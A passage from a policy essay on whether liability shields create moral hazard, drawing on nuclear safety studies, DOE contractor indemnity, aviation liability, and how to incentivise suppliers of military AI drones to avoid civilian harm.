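The best-known study of real safety records, Hausman (2014), *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, covers a different financial pressure. Around 2000, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power at market prices. The new owners lost more money when a reactor shut down. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. In a replication, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect in data from before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*.

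The study found no sign that the profit motive made the plants more dangerous. But Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and he thinks the result depends on having a regulator that can close unsafe plants. The liability limit applied to both groups of reactors, so the study cannot show what would happen without it.

A limit on liability may matter less than it seems, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) makes this argument about developers of advanced AI. A drone company worth $20 million can lose only $20 million, whether its mistake does $100 million of damage or $1 billion. Trout would therefore set the limit well above what developers could pay on their own and require them to buy insurance.

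Trout also describes how nuclear companies police one another, partly because an accident at one plant damages public trust in all of them. The industry's own safety body once helped force out a utility's chief executive by showing its ignored warnings to the board and the regulator. Launch companies do not share the cost of one another's accidents, and they pay no premium for the government's promise. In that respect the promise resembles the federal terrorism insurance programme. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls that programme a "straight subsidy" and reports some evidence that it has led to moral hazard.

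### Contractors that the state protects completely

The companies and universities that run nuclear laboratories and weapons plants for the Department of Energy are a closer parallel to military suppliers. The department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains that the government covers their liability for nuclear accidents, up to about $13.7 billion per accident in the United States. The protection applies even to gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The contractors do not have to buy insurance, and the main nuclear insurer has routinely declined to cover them.

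In 1988 Congress made this protection from liability mandatory, but it also let the Department of Energy fine protected contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. The department can cancel the whole fine if a contractor promptly reports and corrects the problem itself, according to a department description of the programme. This gives contractors a reason to reveal carelessness, which makes it easier to observe.

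GAO found in 1999 that the Department of Energy's fines had drawn more attention to safety problems. But a third of the $1.8 million in fines went unpaid because some non-profit contractors were exempt. Congress replaced that exemption in 2005 with a limit based on the contractors' fees. GAO's *Department of Energy Should Strengthen Its Enforcement Program* adds that contract terms had not dealt adequately with safety problems. A later GAO report criticised the department for rarely using its enforcement powers and failing to protect whistleblowers, according to *GAO Report Confirms DOE Has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers* by the watchdog group POGO.

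The department says its indemnity makes contractors more careful, mainly because it attracts better contractors and comes with safety rules. It doesn't compare them with unprotected contractors, and most of the outside comments supporting its view came from the industry. Its experience shows that a government can fully protect contractors from liability and still penalize them, but not that penalties encourage as much care as liability would.

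### What a supplier loses when its software harms civilians

The danger of military AI also depends on both the supplier and the military. A drone's developer, for example, chooses the training data and runs tests, while the army decides where to send the drone and how much checking to do. But the contractor defence and the government's immunity can leave victims with nearly all the loss.

Suppose $1 million of extra training data would prevent the deaths of two farmers. At the FAA's value of $3 million per casualty, the data is worth $6 million. If the contractor defence applies, the supplier saves nothing by buying the data. The army might save two condolence payments of $2,500 each. On these figures, the model predicts that the supplier and the army will both take too little care, and that the shortfall will be much larger than for launches.

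The supplier has reasons other than liability to avoid mistakes. An army will not keep buying drones that waste attacks by hitting tractors instead of tanks, and bad publicity can drive away employees and customers. But the army is more likely to notice an escaped tank than a dead farmer, so the supplier has a stronger reason to prevent missed targets than strikes on the wrong people. Secrecy also shields its reputation from its mistakes. Even when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the reason was contract terms, not harm to civilians.

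Shielding a supplier could make the military more careful if the military then had to bear the loss. Some evidence for this comes from small aircraft. A 1994 American law freed manufacturers from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that cut-off to study how owners and pilots responded. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post by Tabarrok.

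The manufacturers had built those planes years earlier and no longer controlled them, so the study measures only the users' care. Pilots also risk their own lives, while a soldier who launches a drone does not share the farmer's danger. The result therefore supports making the military pay, but not a rule under which nobody pays. Trout adds that users can do less to prevent harm as AI becomes more autonomous. This makes shielding the developer riskier with the drone than with Maven, where an officer can still reject a target.

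### What could replace liability

Under a conditional indemnity, the government would pay victims in every case and recover the money from the supplier only if the supplier had not taken due care. For the drone, due care might mean independent tests in agreed conditions, prompt disclosure of known faults and new tests after each update. Software can keep detailed records, which makes some care easier to observe than in a rocket factory. The quality of a test is harder to judge, and an enemy's tricks can quickly make the agreed tests outdated. Brennan and colleagues see the same difficulty with terrorism, because terrorists respond to each new precaution. A supplier might also meet every written condition but ignore an obvious, unlisted danger.

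The army could tie payment to test results by holding back $5 million of a $50 million contract until independent testers confirmed that the drone met its error limit. If $1 million of extra training data raised the chance of passing from 60% to 90%, the supplier's expected payment would rise by $1.5 million, so it would buy the data. This gives the supplier a reason to improve the drone before anyone dies, and no family has to prove a claim. But the supplier could train the software to pass the test instead of making it safer, so the testers would need to keep their test recordings secret and change them often.

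Exclusion from future contracts could hurt a large supplier more than any fine. The threat is weak if the military has no other supplier, and it could lead suppliers to hide their mistakes if reporting them meant losing contracts. The military would do better to exclude companies that hide faults or refuse to fix them, and to impose smaller penalties when companies report their own faults.

### Evidence that would decide the question

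Researchers would need to compare similar suppliers with different levels of protection. The April 2026 ruling in *Hencely* may allow one such comparison, because it removed a broad protection that some appeals courts had given contractors in war zones. If those contractors then spent more on safety or had fewer accidents than contractors whose protection had not changed, that would be good evidence of moral hazard. The comparison would be imperfect, since a contractor cannot always predict which court will hear a claim.

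The Pentagon could produce better evidence about military AI. It could tie payment to test results in a randomly chosen set of contracts, then have independent testers measure how often each supplier's software mistook civilian vehicles for military ones. Separately, it could make some commands pay compensation for civilian harm from their own budgets and see whether they checked targets more carefully. Civilian deaths alone would be a poor measure, because a command that stopped investigating its strikes would record fewer deaths and appear safer.

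If suppliers protected from liability tested as thoroughly and made as few mistakes as those that can be held liable, the argument for developer liability would have to rest on compensation for victims. If protected suppliers did worse, unconditional protection would be hard to defend, even if the government paid every victim in full.
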